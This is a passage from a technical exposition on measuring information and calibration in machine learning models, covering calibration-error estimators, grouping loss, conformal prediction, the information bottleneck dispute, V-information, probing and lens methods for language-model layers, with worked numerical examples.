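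The patient model has only two outputs, so each can have its own bin. Most models give nearly every case a different score, so the result depends on how the scores are grouped into bins. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the cases in a bin from 0.9 to 1 have a score of 0.92 and are right 97% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.98 and are right 93% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its gap is zero, although every score is off by 0.05. Narrow bins can have gaps even when the model is perfectly calibrated, because accuracy varies by chance when a bin has few cases. For a model that is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, the average gap is 0.097 in a bin of ten such cases and about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. These chance gaps don't cancel out across bins, because the formula takes absolute values.

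Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration they had set. With 200 cases and the usual 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model appeared to have a large calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and using bins with equal numbers of cases reduced it. They also used calibration estimates to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard estimate led to the best method for three classifiers, and an estimate with an adaptive number of bins did so for seven. They judged which method was best from curves fitted to the data, so the comparison isn't exact. On 200 questions, a difference as small as the one between the volunteer's 0.053 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.069 could easily be due to chance.

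Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias and found the number of bins that minimises those limits. But no estimator always works, because when every case has a different score, we see only one outcome per score and must assume something about how the frequency changes between neighbouring scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without such assumptions no method can reliably estimate the squared version of the error.

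*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins by extending the idea of the best post-processing to absolute gaps. The method fits a recalibration function on part of the data, then averages the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score over the remaining cases, reversing the sign wherever the function lowers the score. For the high-scoring patients, the outcome minus the score averages −0.15, and a function that correctly lowers their scores turns this into +0.15. A function that moves a score in the wrong direction reduces the estimate, so on average the method can't exaggerate the error. In tests where the true error was known, the method was among the most accurate of 17 for two labels and the most accurate of five for more than two.

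### Grouping loss: different cases with the same score

A calibrated score of 0.6 may still be wrong for everyone who receives it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer model that assigns this score to two groups of patients. Everyone in the first group has cancer, compared with only 20% of the second. If the groups are equally large, 60% of these patients have cancer, so a reliability diagram shows no miscalibration at this score.

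The cost of treating such cases alike is the grouping loss. It is part of the refinement error, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split as follows, with X for the features:

H(Y|S) = I(Y;X|S) + H(Y|X)

The conditional mutual information I(Y;X|S) is the grouping loss, the information about the outcome that the features contain but the score does not. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the features, and only new features can lower it. In the cancer example, the entropy at a score of 0.6 is 0.971 bits. If the model distinguished the groups, the average entropy would be 0.361 bits, so the grouping loss is 0.610 bits.

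Measuring the grouping loss on real data is harder, because nobody knows each patient's true probability. For instance, we can't tell from the table of 1,000 patients how much of the 0.722 bits is grouping loss. All of it could be, if a better model could diagnose everyone from the same records, or none, if the records hold no more information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compute a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar scores and fit a decision tree that splits them into regions where the model is right more or less often. They then measure on other data how much accuracy differs between the regions, and correct for chance and for the width of the score bins. The method misses differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger.

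They applied this method to 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in their training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss only on topics it had not trained on. A good calibration curve is therefore weakest as evidence that individual predictions are accurate when the data are unlike the training data.

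Chatbots can have the same problem. A model that states 80% confidence in all its answers about people might be right 95% of the time about celebrities and 65% of the time about everyone else. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) compares error rates across subgroups of answers with the same stated confidence to find such differences. Developers can then recalibrate each subgroup separately. This does reduce the refinement error, because the new score depends on both the old score and the subgroup.

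### Conformal prediction

Instead of a probability, a model can return a set of labels that should include the right one. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the output of any classifier, calibrated or not. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, which works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model didn't train on.
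2. Give each a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an error rate α, and rank the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every label whose nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, and the set then contains the correct label. In general, barring ties,

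1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but data from a new scanner or a different hospital may not. The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. If a tenth of the patients are children, a method that includes the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and only 45% of children still has 90% coverage overall.

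Coverage alone is no more informative than calibration alone, since a set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the right one. What a doctor wants is a small set, and Correia and colleagues proved that its size is related to conditional entropy. For K labels, sets of size m and a large number of held-out cases, one of their bounds is approximately

H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + (1 − α) E[log₂ m] + α E[log₂(K − m)]

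The average of log₂ m covers the cases where the set contains the correct label, and the other average covers the rest. The bound follows from identifying the label in two stages. Learning whether the set contains the correct label takes h(α) bits, the entropy of an event with probability α. Identifying the label then takes at most log₂ m bits if it is in the set and at most log₂(K − m) bits if it is not. With 100 labels and an error rate of 10%, the remaining uncertainty is at most 2.93 bits if every set contains four labels and at most 2.03 bits if every set contains two.

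Under the bound, small sets with good coverage prove that the features are informative, but large sets may just mean that the model is poor. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) reasonably uses the bound to justify comparing conformal methods for language models by set size when their error rates are similar.

Correia and colleagues also trained image classifiers to minimise their bounds. On CIFAR-100 at 99% coverage, a network trained on ordinary log loss returned 19.7 labels on average. Training on a bound that also uses the model's own probabilities reduced this to 14.6, but training on the bound above raised it to 40.3, perhaps because set size alone is too weak a signal to learn from. In another experiment, they gave the ordinary network each image's broad category, one of 20, and the sets shrank to 10.3 labels, as the theory suggests. But each category contains only five labels, so listing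 those five would have given smaller sets with perfect coverage.

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, found a closer connection between prediction sets and information. They define a set's loss as the number of labels in it, plus a penalty of 1/λ if the correct label is missing, where λ is between 0 and 1. Including a label adds 1 to the loss, and leaving out a label with probability p adds p/λ on average, so the best set contains every label with a probability of at least λ. When the best set is used at each λ, a label's expected contribution to the loss, integrated over λ, is p − p ln p, and the total over all labels is 1 plus the entropy in nats. A new feature's mutual information with the label is therefore exactly the reduction in expected loss that it brings, averaged over all values of λ.

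A conformal method with fixed coverage uses a single cutoff, so the reduction in set size reflects only the part of the information near that value of λ. The feature with the most mutual information therefore isn't always the one that shrinks the sets most. Zhang and Bates proved upper and lower bounds on the reduction in terms of the information near λ, with allowances for model error and limited data. They also added parts of an image representation one at a time on a task with 100 labels. At 90% coverage, choosing the parts by set size gave an average of 12.6 labels, compared with 13.8 when choosing by mutual information and 14.2 when choosing at random. Choosing by set size was bound to have some advantage on this measure, but the gap shows that the two criteria choose different features. A hospital deciding which blood test to add should therefore first decide whether its doctors will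 see a probability or a list of possible diagnoses.

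## How can the information inside a neural network be measured?

The refinement error depends only on a model's final score, which a neural network computes layer by layer. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, that the next layer takes as input. To explain a prediction or find where a network loses information, researchers would like to know how many bits each layer holds about the label.

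Mutual information is an obvious but limited way to measure the information inside a neural network. If X is the input, Y the label and L the activations of one layer, then I(X;L) should measure how much of the input the layer keeps, and I(L;Y) how much the layer reveals about the label. But in many networks, the true values of both are the same before and after training. Researchers came to recognize this limitation during a dispute about how networks learn.

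### The information bottleneck dispute

In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that a good summary of an input keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest. Their information bottleneck method looks for the summary L that minimises

I(X;L) − β I(L;Y)

where β is the number of bits about the input that are worth keeping for one bit about the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training solves this problem without any instruction to do so. They trained small networks, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, to give yes-or-no labels to 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. Each neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. To compute the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the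 bin that each activation fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input while keeping what they had about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression largely explains why such networks don't overfit. They attributed compression to the randomness of the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step.

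In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) replied that none of these claims holds in general. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, compression disappeared from every layer except the last, which still used an S-shaped function. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed its input but still overfitted badly, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness, produced just as much compression.

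Saxe and colleagues explained the tanh result with a single neuron. Its input x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its output is tanh(wx). With a weight w of 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and their entropy is 4.88 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly all outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the entropy is 1.15 bits. Weights tend to grow during training, so the information measured by binning falls. But no information about x is actually lost, because x can still be calculated from a precise enough reading of the output.

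Later results have been mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the range of the activations and found compression in some ReLU networks but not in others. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Schwartz-Ziv and a new co-author later studied infinitely wide networks, where the calculation is feasible, and found no compression phase.

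*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports two similar phases in the training of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers compare each list of activations with a set of random directions, instead of using bins, and measure how evenly the activations spread over those directions. Models with a higher ratio of I(L;Y) to I(X;L) tended to do better on six benchmarks, so the ratio is a promising summary of how a model arranges its activations. But the estimate blurs the activations by an amount that the researchers choose, so, like binning, it can fall even when the activations still determine the input.

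### Why the true value is infinite or constant

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. If the input is a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, its exact value has infinitely many digits. The tanh function preserves all of them because it maps different inputs to different outputs, so I(X;L), the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations, is infinite. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a tutorial, states a general theorem that, for tanh and similar functions, this information is infinite in every layer for almost all weights, even if deeper layers have fewer neurons.

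With a finite list of inputs, the information is finite but constant. The 4,096 equally likely patterns have an entropy of 12 bits, and almost any choice of weights gives each pattern its own activations. So I(X;L) is 12 bits in every tanh layer, including the layer with only two neurons, and it stays at 12 bits throughout training. Likewise, I(L;Y) always equals I(X;Y), which was about 0.99 bits in this experiment. (ReLU can send many inputs to zero, so ReLU layers can lose information.)

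The binned curves measure how many bins the activations occupy and how evenly they fill them, which shows whether a layer gathers its inputs into tight clusters. But the bins are not part of the network, and different bins give different curves. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognised part of this problem and suggested that adding a little noise would make mutual information sensitive to the complexity of what a network computes, but the result then depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

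Even when mutual information is finite and informative, it is hard to estimate from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that if a method gives a lower bound that is very likely to be correct for any distribution of the data, that bound can't be much larger than the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that certifying a lower bound of n bits takes about 2ⁿ samples, so 40 bits would take about a trillion.

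I(L;Y) is much smaller, because it can't exceed the entropy of the label, but binning fails to estimate it for a different reason. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, hardly any two cases share the same combination of bins. Each occupied combination then contains a single case, which seems to leave no uncertainty about the label. The estimate therefore equals the full entropy of the label, even in a network that has learned nothing.

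### V-information

A scrambled scan is as informative as the original when measured by mutual information, which sets no limit on the reader's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that are encrypted. Anyone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. V-information measures only what a reader with such limits can extract.

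The researcher first chooses a predictive family V, which is a set of functions. Each function f takes an input x, or a blank ∅ in its place, and returns a probability for every label. The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance: if any function in V can output a certain list of probabilities, then V must contain a function that outputs that list for every input and for the blank. The definitions are

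H_V(Y) = lowest E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)] over f in V

H_V(Y|X) = lowest E[−log₂ f[X](Y)] over f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where "lowest" includes a value that the functions approach but never quite reach. V-information is thus the drop in log loss when the best reader in the family sees the input instead of a blank. Optional ignorance ensures that seeing the input never hurts, so V-information can't be negative. A linear formula meets the condition, because setting its weights to zero makes it ignore the input.

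The split of log loss into calibration and refinement error also shows how V-information relates to mutual information. If the family can at least state the overall label frequencies, then

I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − lowest E[KL(P(Y|X)‖f[X])]

The second term is the average surprise added by the best reader's inability to match the true probabilities. If V contains every function, this term is zero and V-information equals mutual information. If X and Y are independent, both measures are zero.

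Unlike mutual information, V-information can rise when someone processes the data. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it lets an ordinary reader learn much more from the message. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about terminology, since the inequality still holds for Shannon information. V-information is also asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the product is hard, so a reader with limited time can extract far more about the product from the primes than about the primes from the product.

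V-information is also easier to estimate. With N samples and a probability of at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − estimate| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

in nats. Here B is the largest size that the logarithm of a stated probability can have, and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well functions from the family can fit pure noise in N samples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many samples cut the possible error by a factor of ten. If readers never state a probability below 1%, the second term at 95% confidence is 0.36 bits with 10,000 samples and 0.036 bits with a million. That is a loose guarantee for a label that carries at most 1 bit, and for a large neural network R can make the bound useless. But the number of samples no longer grows exponentially with the information.

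Xu and colleagues also tested V-information on videos of handwritten digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't reveal their order. When they measured V-information with a neural network, it tended to fall as the frames grew further apart, and they could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

### Pointwise V-information

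Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single cases. They train one model g′ on inputs and labels and another model g on blanks and labels, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct label of a new case:

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The average of pointwise V-information (PVI) over cases is the V-information. For the 1,000 patients, suppose that g′ converts a score of 0.95 into an 80% chance of illness, and that g gives everyone a 50% chance. An ill patient with this score has a PVI of log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.678 bits. A healthy patient with the same score has a PVI of log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.322 bits, which is negative because g′ gave the true outcome a lower probability than g did. The average is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits, which matches the mutual information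 because g′ makes the best possible use of the score.

A very negative PVI can indicate an error in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the sentences with the lowest PVI in a grammar dataset were wrongly labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One of the lowest was "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset counts as ungrammatical. On a large set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, largely the same cases were hard for four language models, with correlations above 0.80. The correlations for grammar were lower, between 0.40 and 0.65. Calculating PVI requires the correct label, so it can't be used as a confidence score for new predictions without a further step.

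Estimates of V-information are distorted by any miscalibration of the model that produces them. A reader that treated the patient scores of 0.95 and 0.05 as true probabilities would have a log loss of 0.924 bits, and the estimate would be 0.076 bits instead of 0.278. Miscalibration probably also explains why the estimates of Ethayarajh and colleagues had fallen to their lowest level after ten epochs of training, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Recalibrating the reader before measuring its log loss would distinguish lost information from miscalibration.

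### An example: XOR

Suppose an input consists of two independent coin tosses, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The label is their XOR, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. The label has an entropy of 1 bit and the input determines it, so the mutual information I(X;Y) between input and label is 1 bit. Either toss alone gives no information about the label, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 once that toss is known.

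Now let V be the family of linear readers. Such a reader computes a raw score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability that the label is 1. To succeed, it needs positive scores for (0,1) and (1,0) and negative scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But whatever the weights,

z(0,1) + z(1,0) = z(0,0) + z(1,1)

since both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Any confidence the reader gains on some patterns it loses on others, and log loss punishes confident mistakes more than it rewards confident successes. The best linear reader therefore gives a probability of 1/2 every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the input, so the V-information is zero.

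A hidden layer with two ReLU neurons can fix this. One neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the other h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear reader of h₁ and h₂ can use the raw score 10(h₁ − 2h₂ − 1/2), which is 5 when the label is 1 and −5 when it is 0. The correct label then gets a probability of 99.3%, so the loss is 0.01 bits and the reader extracts 0.99 bits. Larger weights bring the extracted information arbitrarily close to 1 bit. The layer leaves the Shannon information about the label at 1 bit but raises the information that a linear reader can use from 0 to nearly 1 bit.

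The same layer shows how sensitive I(X;L) is to small changes in the weights. The four input patterns have an entropy of 2 bits, but the layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same activations, so I(X;L) is only 1.5 bits. Changing h₁ to ReLU(1.001x₁ + x₂) gives all four patterns different activations and raises I(X;L) to 2 bits, although the network behaves almost exactly as before and the information a linear reader can use hardly changes.

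### The answer depends on the reader

A probe with its own hidden layer could extract the full bit directly from x₁ and x₂, so the first layer contributes nothing for that family of probes. A statement like "this layer holds 0.99 bits about the label" is therefore incomplete without the family of probes it applies to. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about language models. If a program gave every sentence a unique whole number, the number would be as informative, in Shannon's sense, as the model's activations. The activations are more useful only to a probe that can't look up what each number stands for.

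In practice, the reader is often a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a layer's activations. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. They also measure what a layer R adds to a simpler baseline B, such as the identity of a word:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

Without the baseline, a layer that encodes only the grammar of ambiguous words would look worse than a list of words, since most words aren't ambiguous. Correcting for the baseline can change how information seems to develop from layer to layer in a language model.

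Choosing too weak a reader can make information seem absent when it isn't. Xu and colleagues examined methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a dataset's features so that later decisions can't depend on it. These methods train the features until one kind of neural network can no longer predict the attribute. On three standard datasets, networks of a different kind could often still extract it. A V-information of zero is therefore evidence about only one family of readers, and ruling out a leak requires trying strong ones. Measuring what the next layer of a network can use calls for a family that resembles that layer.

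### Reading the on/off pattern of ReLU networks

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) avoids both bins and probes by using a structure that ReLU networks already have. Each ReLU neuron is either on, when it receives a positive number, or off. The on/off pattern of all neurons up to a given layer divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a linear formula. The region Π takes only finitely many values, so its mutual information with the label is always well defined. The paper proves that

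I(L;Y) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;L|Π) − I(Y;Π|L)

The first term, the routing information, is what the region alone reveals about the label. The second is the information that the exact activations add within a region. The third corrects for regions with overlapping activations, where someone who sees only the activations can't tell which region an input came from. In the XOR network, the pattern is off–off for (0,0), on–off for (0,1) and (1,0), and on–on for (1,1). The pattern determines the label, so the routing information is the full 1 bit.

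One can estimate the routing information by running the network on some data and counting how often each label occurs in each region. In 75 small networks trained on three datasets, the estimates agreed well with three established methods, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.92. These correlations pool datasets whose labels have entropies of 0.95, 2.64 and 3.32 bits, which makes high correlations easier to reach. The paper treats the comparison as a consistency check, because the methods could share a bias. The estimates also rose from layer to layer, but this had to happen because the pattern includes all earlier layers, so going deeper can only split the regions further.

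A more serious limit is that wide networks divide the data too finely. When almost every case has its own region, the estimate equals the entropy of the label whatever the network has learned, as also happens with fine bins. The paper therefore recommends reporting the number of occupied regions divided by the number of cases, and distrusting estimates when this ratio is near 1. It also merges regions whose linear formulas are nearly the same. Merging helped in networks with 15 neurons per layer but made almost no difference with 50.

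A test with shuffled labels shows that a high estimate can be misleading. A wide network trained on randomly reassigned labels classified only 15.9% of cases correctly, about as good as guessing among the seven classes, yet its routing information about the true labels was 2.43 bits out of a possible 2.64. Cases of the same class lay close together in the data, so any fine division of the space would separate the classes fairly well. In a narrow network, shuffling reduced the estimate from 1.95 to 1.41 bits. The method is therefore most useful for small networks and alongside a shuffled control. In convolutional and residual networks, nearly every case has its own region, and the paper leaves these networks for future work.

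### The evidence-error plane

*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) compares the evidence in a network's outputs with the errors it makes. The paper treats classification as a series of tests, one for each class, of whether an input belongs to that class. The evidence D is the KL divergence between the distributions of the network's raw scores for inputs in the class and for all other inputs, averaged over the classes. The error measure is P = −log₂ β, where β is the share of cases that the tests miss, so a miss rate of 1% gives 6.6 bits. Each network can then be plotted as a point with coordinates D and P.

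A classical result, Stein's lemma, links the two. Suppose someone sees n independent inputs, all from the same class, and keeps the false alarm rate below a fixed level. For large n, the lowest possible miss rate falls roughly as 2^(−nD). Aksoy and colleagues apply this with n = 1 and conclude that P should not be much above D. They call a network inefficient if P is far below D, since it would then be failing to use evidence it has.

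The first check uses two classes that follow normal distributions in four dimensions, with means one standard deviation apart. The divergence between the classes, which is the supposed limit on P, is 0.72 bits. The trained network came very close to the lowest possible error rate of 31%, but that rate gives a P of 1.70 bits, more than twice the supposed limit. Even a coin toss, which uses no evidence, exceeds the limit, because it misses half the cases and so has a P of 1 bit. The limit describes how errors shrink as observations accumulate and doesn't constrain a single prediction.

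The table gives some of their results for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and for small artificial images that contain a noisy white row or column. All values are in bits.

| Network | Artificial images: D | Artificial images: P | MNIST: D | MNIST: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.5 | 7.3 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| Convolutional | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Linear | 0.9 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
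| Spiking | 25.1 | 7.3 | 238.0 | 4.4 |
| Divergence of the inputs | 26.6 | – | 258.8 | – |

On the artificial images, the fully connected network lies almost exactly on the line where P equals D, and two others lie slightly beyond it. On MNIST, the fully connected network misses about 4% of cases and is about 10 bits short of the line, which Aksoy and colleagues interpret as inefficiency. But if the classes don't overlap at all, the true divergence is infinite, so the researchers add a tiny amount of noise to keep it finite. They report that the estimates barely change with the amount of noise. The true divergence between such classes would grow without limit as the noise shrank, though, so a stable estimate probably reflects the spacing of the sampled images. The very high values for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, are even less certain, because the estimator assumes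 continuous internal states and theirs take only finitely many values.

The plane is more convincing as a guide to what repeated observations would achieve. When Aksoy and colleagues combined a small network's predictions for several inputs from the same class by voting, the errors fell towards the limit, as Stein's lemma suggests, but only once training had built up enough evidence in the network's outputs. For a single image, the 10-bit gap doesn't show that the network is wasting information. To test that, one could train a new classifier on the same outputs and check whether its log loss on new images is lower than the recalibrated network's.

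## Can information measures trace how a model reaches a prediction?

To explain a prediction, researchers want to follow the whole computation that produced it. In a language model, this computation runs through the layers, often several dozen for each token, and in many models also through reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Information measures reduce each stage to a single number, which makes a long computation easy to plot, but readers can easily misread the plot.

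### The residual stream and the logit lens

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its state, for each position in the text. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the state:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + update_ℓ

This running total is called the residual stream. One part of the update, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest depends only on the position's own state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position by a matrix W to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

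The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6, gain probability from layer to layer, and rank first only at the end.

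The model itself never makes these intermediate predictions, because each layer passes on its state rather than a list of probabilities. An early layer may also arrange information in a way that W can't decode. A variant called the tuned lens therefore adds a linear correction for each layer, trained to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the final prediction. But a readout trained to anticipate the final answer can hide the intermediate steps that researchers want to see. The more recent Jacobian lens measures how small changes to a state affect the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. According to Barez and colleagues, it works best between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and less well for concepts that take several tokens to write.

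### Entropy-Lens

A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the full output of the logit lens is too large to inspect. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) reduces each layer's prediction to its entropy. A token's entropy profile lists these entropies, one per layer. For a longer text, the method joins or averages the profiles of the generated tokens.

Ali and colleagues read a rise in entropy as the model adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model pruning them. To support this reading, they define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability is at least 60%. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, so the set usually grew or shrank instead of being replaced.

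High correlations are unsurprising here, because both numbers measure how widely the same probabilities are spread. But entropy can change while the candidates stay the same. Suppose one token has 60% of the probability and two others have 20% each. If the next layer spreads the remaining 40% evenly over 1,024 tokens, the entropy rises by 3.6 bits, but the leading token is still the only candidate. Entropy can also change because of the lens, if W suits one layer's state better than the next layer's.

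Ali and colleagues compared the entropy profiles of 12 models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters and found that they grouped by family, not by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell as the predictions narrowed. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. Within a family, the profiles lined up once the researchers rescaled them to the same depth.

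Profiles also depend on the task. Ali and colleagues gave six models short stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words or name its main subject. They could identify the task with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 by classifying each profile by its most similar neighbours. Some of this success probably comes from differences in the replies. A word count starts with a number and a story can continue in many ways, so even the final predictions should differ in entropy. But Ali and colleagues report a benefit from using the whole profile.

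To test whether the two kinds of layer matter, Ali and colleagues skipped some of each while the model answered multiple-choice exam questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose did more damage than skipping those where it fell, and in the fourth, it did less. They compared these results with skipping random layers, but those weren't matched by depth. Llama's entropy rises early, so the damage may partly reflect how much later layers depend on early ones.

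### What entropy leaves out

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. Ali and colleagues count this as an advantage, because tokens have no natural order. It also means that a profile can miss the most important step in a prediction. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only two tokens have any probability:

| Layer | Sydney | Canberra | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from previous layer (bits) |
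|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | – |
| 21 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 22 | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 2.54 |

Layer 22 corrects the answer without changing the entropy. The KL divergence from each layer's prediction to the previous layer's does capture the change. Plotting the two measures together would show when the model becomes more certain and when it switches answers, but not whether the new answer is right.

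Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, use a KL divergence to compare positions in a text instead of layers. At any layer,

average entropy = entropy of the average prediction − average KL(prediction‖average prediction)

The last term is the mutual information between the position and the predicted token, and it is zero if the model makes the same prediction at every position. In GPT-2 Large, this term grew with depth on ordinary text. Viswanathan and Park also expanded it into a series of statistical terms, and when they shuffled the tokens, all but the lowest stayed near zero. So the deeper layers' predictions depend on meaningful context, which can't be detected from the entropy of a single token.

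### A peak before the last layers

In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) estimate the mutual information between each layer's state and the correct next token, which entropy profiles do not take into account. In several language models, the estimate rose through the early and middle layers, then fell before the output. They call the peak the generalization ridge, and think the layers there hold knowledge that transfers to new situations, while the last layers increasingly memorise the training data.

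Chang and colleagues' clearest test uses sequences of nine elements such as "S4_N77". The S-values go up by a fixed step and wrap around after 12, like hours on a 13-hour clock, and the N-values are noise. They trained GPT-2 Small to predict the next S-value on the 13-hour clock, tested it on that clock and on clocks of other sizes, and read out its predictions after each of its 12 layers.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, 13-hour clock | Accuracy, other clocks |
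|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Layers 6 and 12 have the same estimate, although the readout never gives the right answer at layer 6 and usually does at layer 12. The estimate at layer 12 can't be Shannon information. By a result called Fano's inequality, a reader who picks the right one of K answers with an error rate of e has a remaining uncertainty of at most

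h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With 13 answers and an error rate of 6.8%, this is 0.60 bits. If the answers are equally likely, they have an entropy of 3.70 bits, so layer 12 must hold at least 3.1 bits about them.

The estimator measures something closer to similarity. It gives each pair of states a score of exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them after scaling to length 1. It then puts the scores in a matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues. Doing the same for the correct tokens, and for the products of the two sets of scores, gives

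estimate = H(states) + H(tokens) − H(products)

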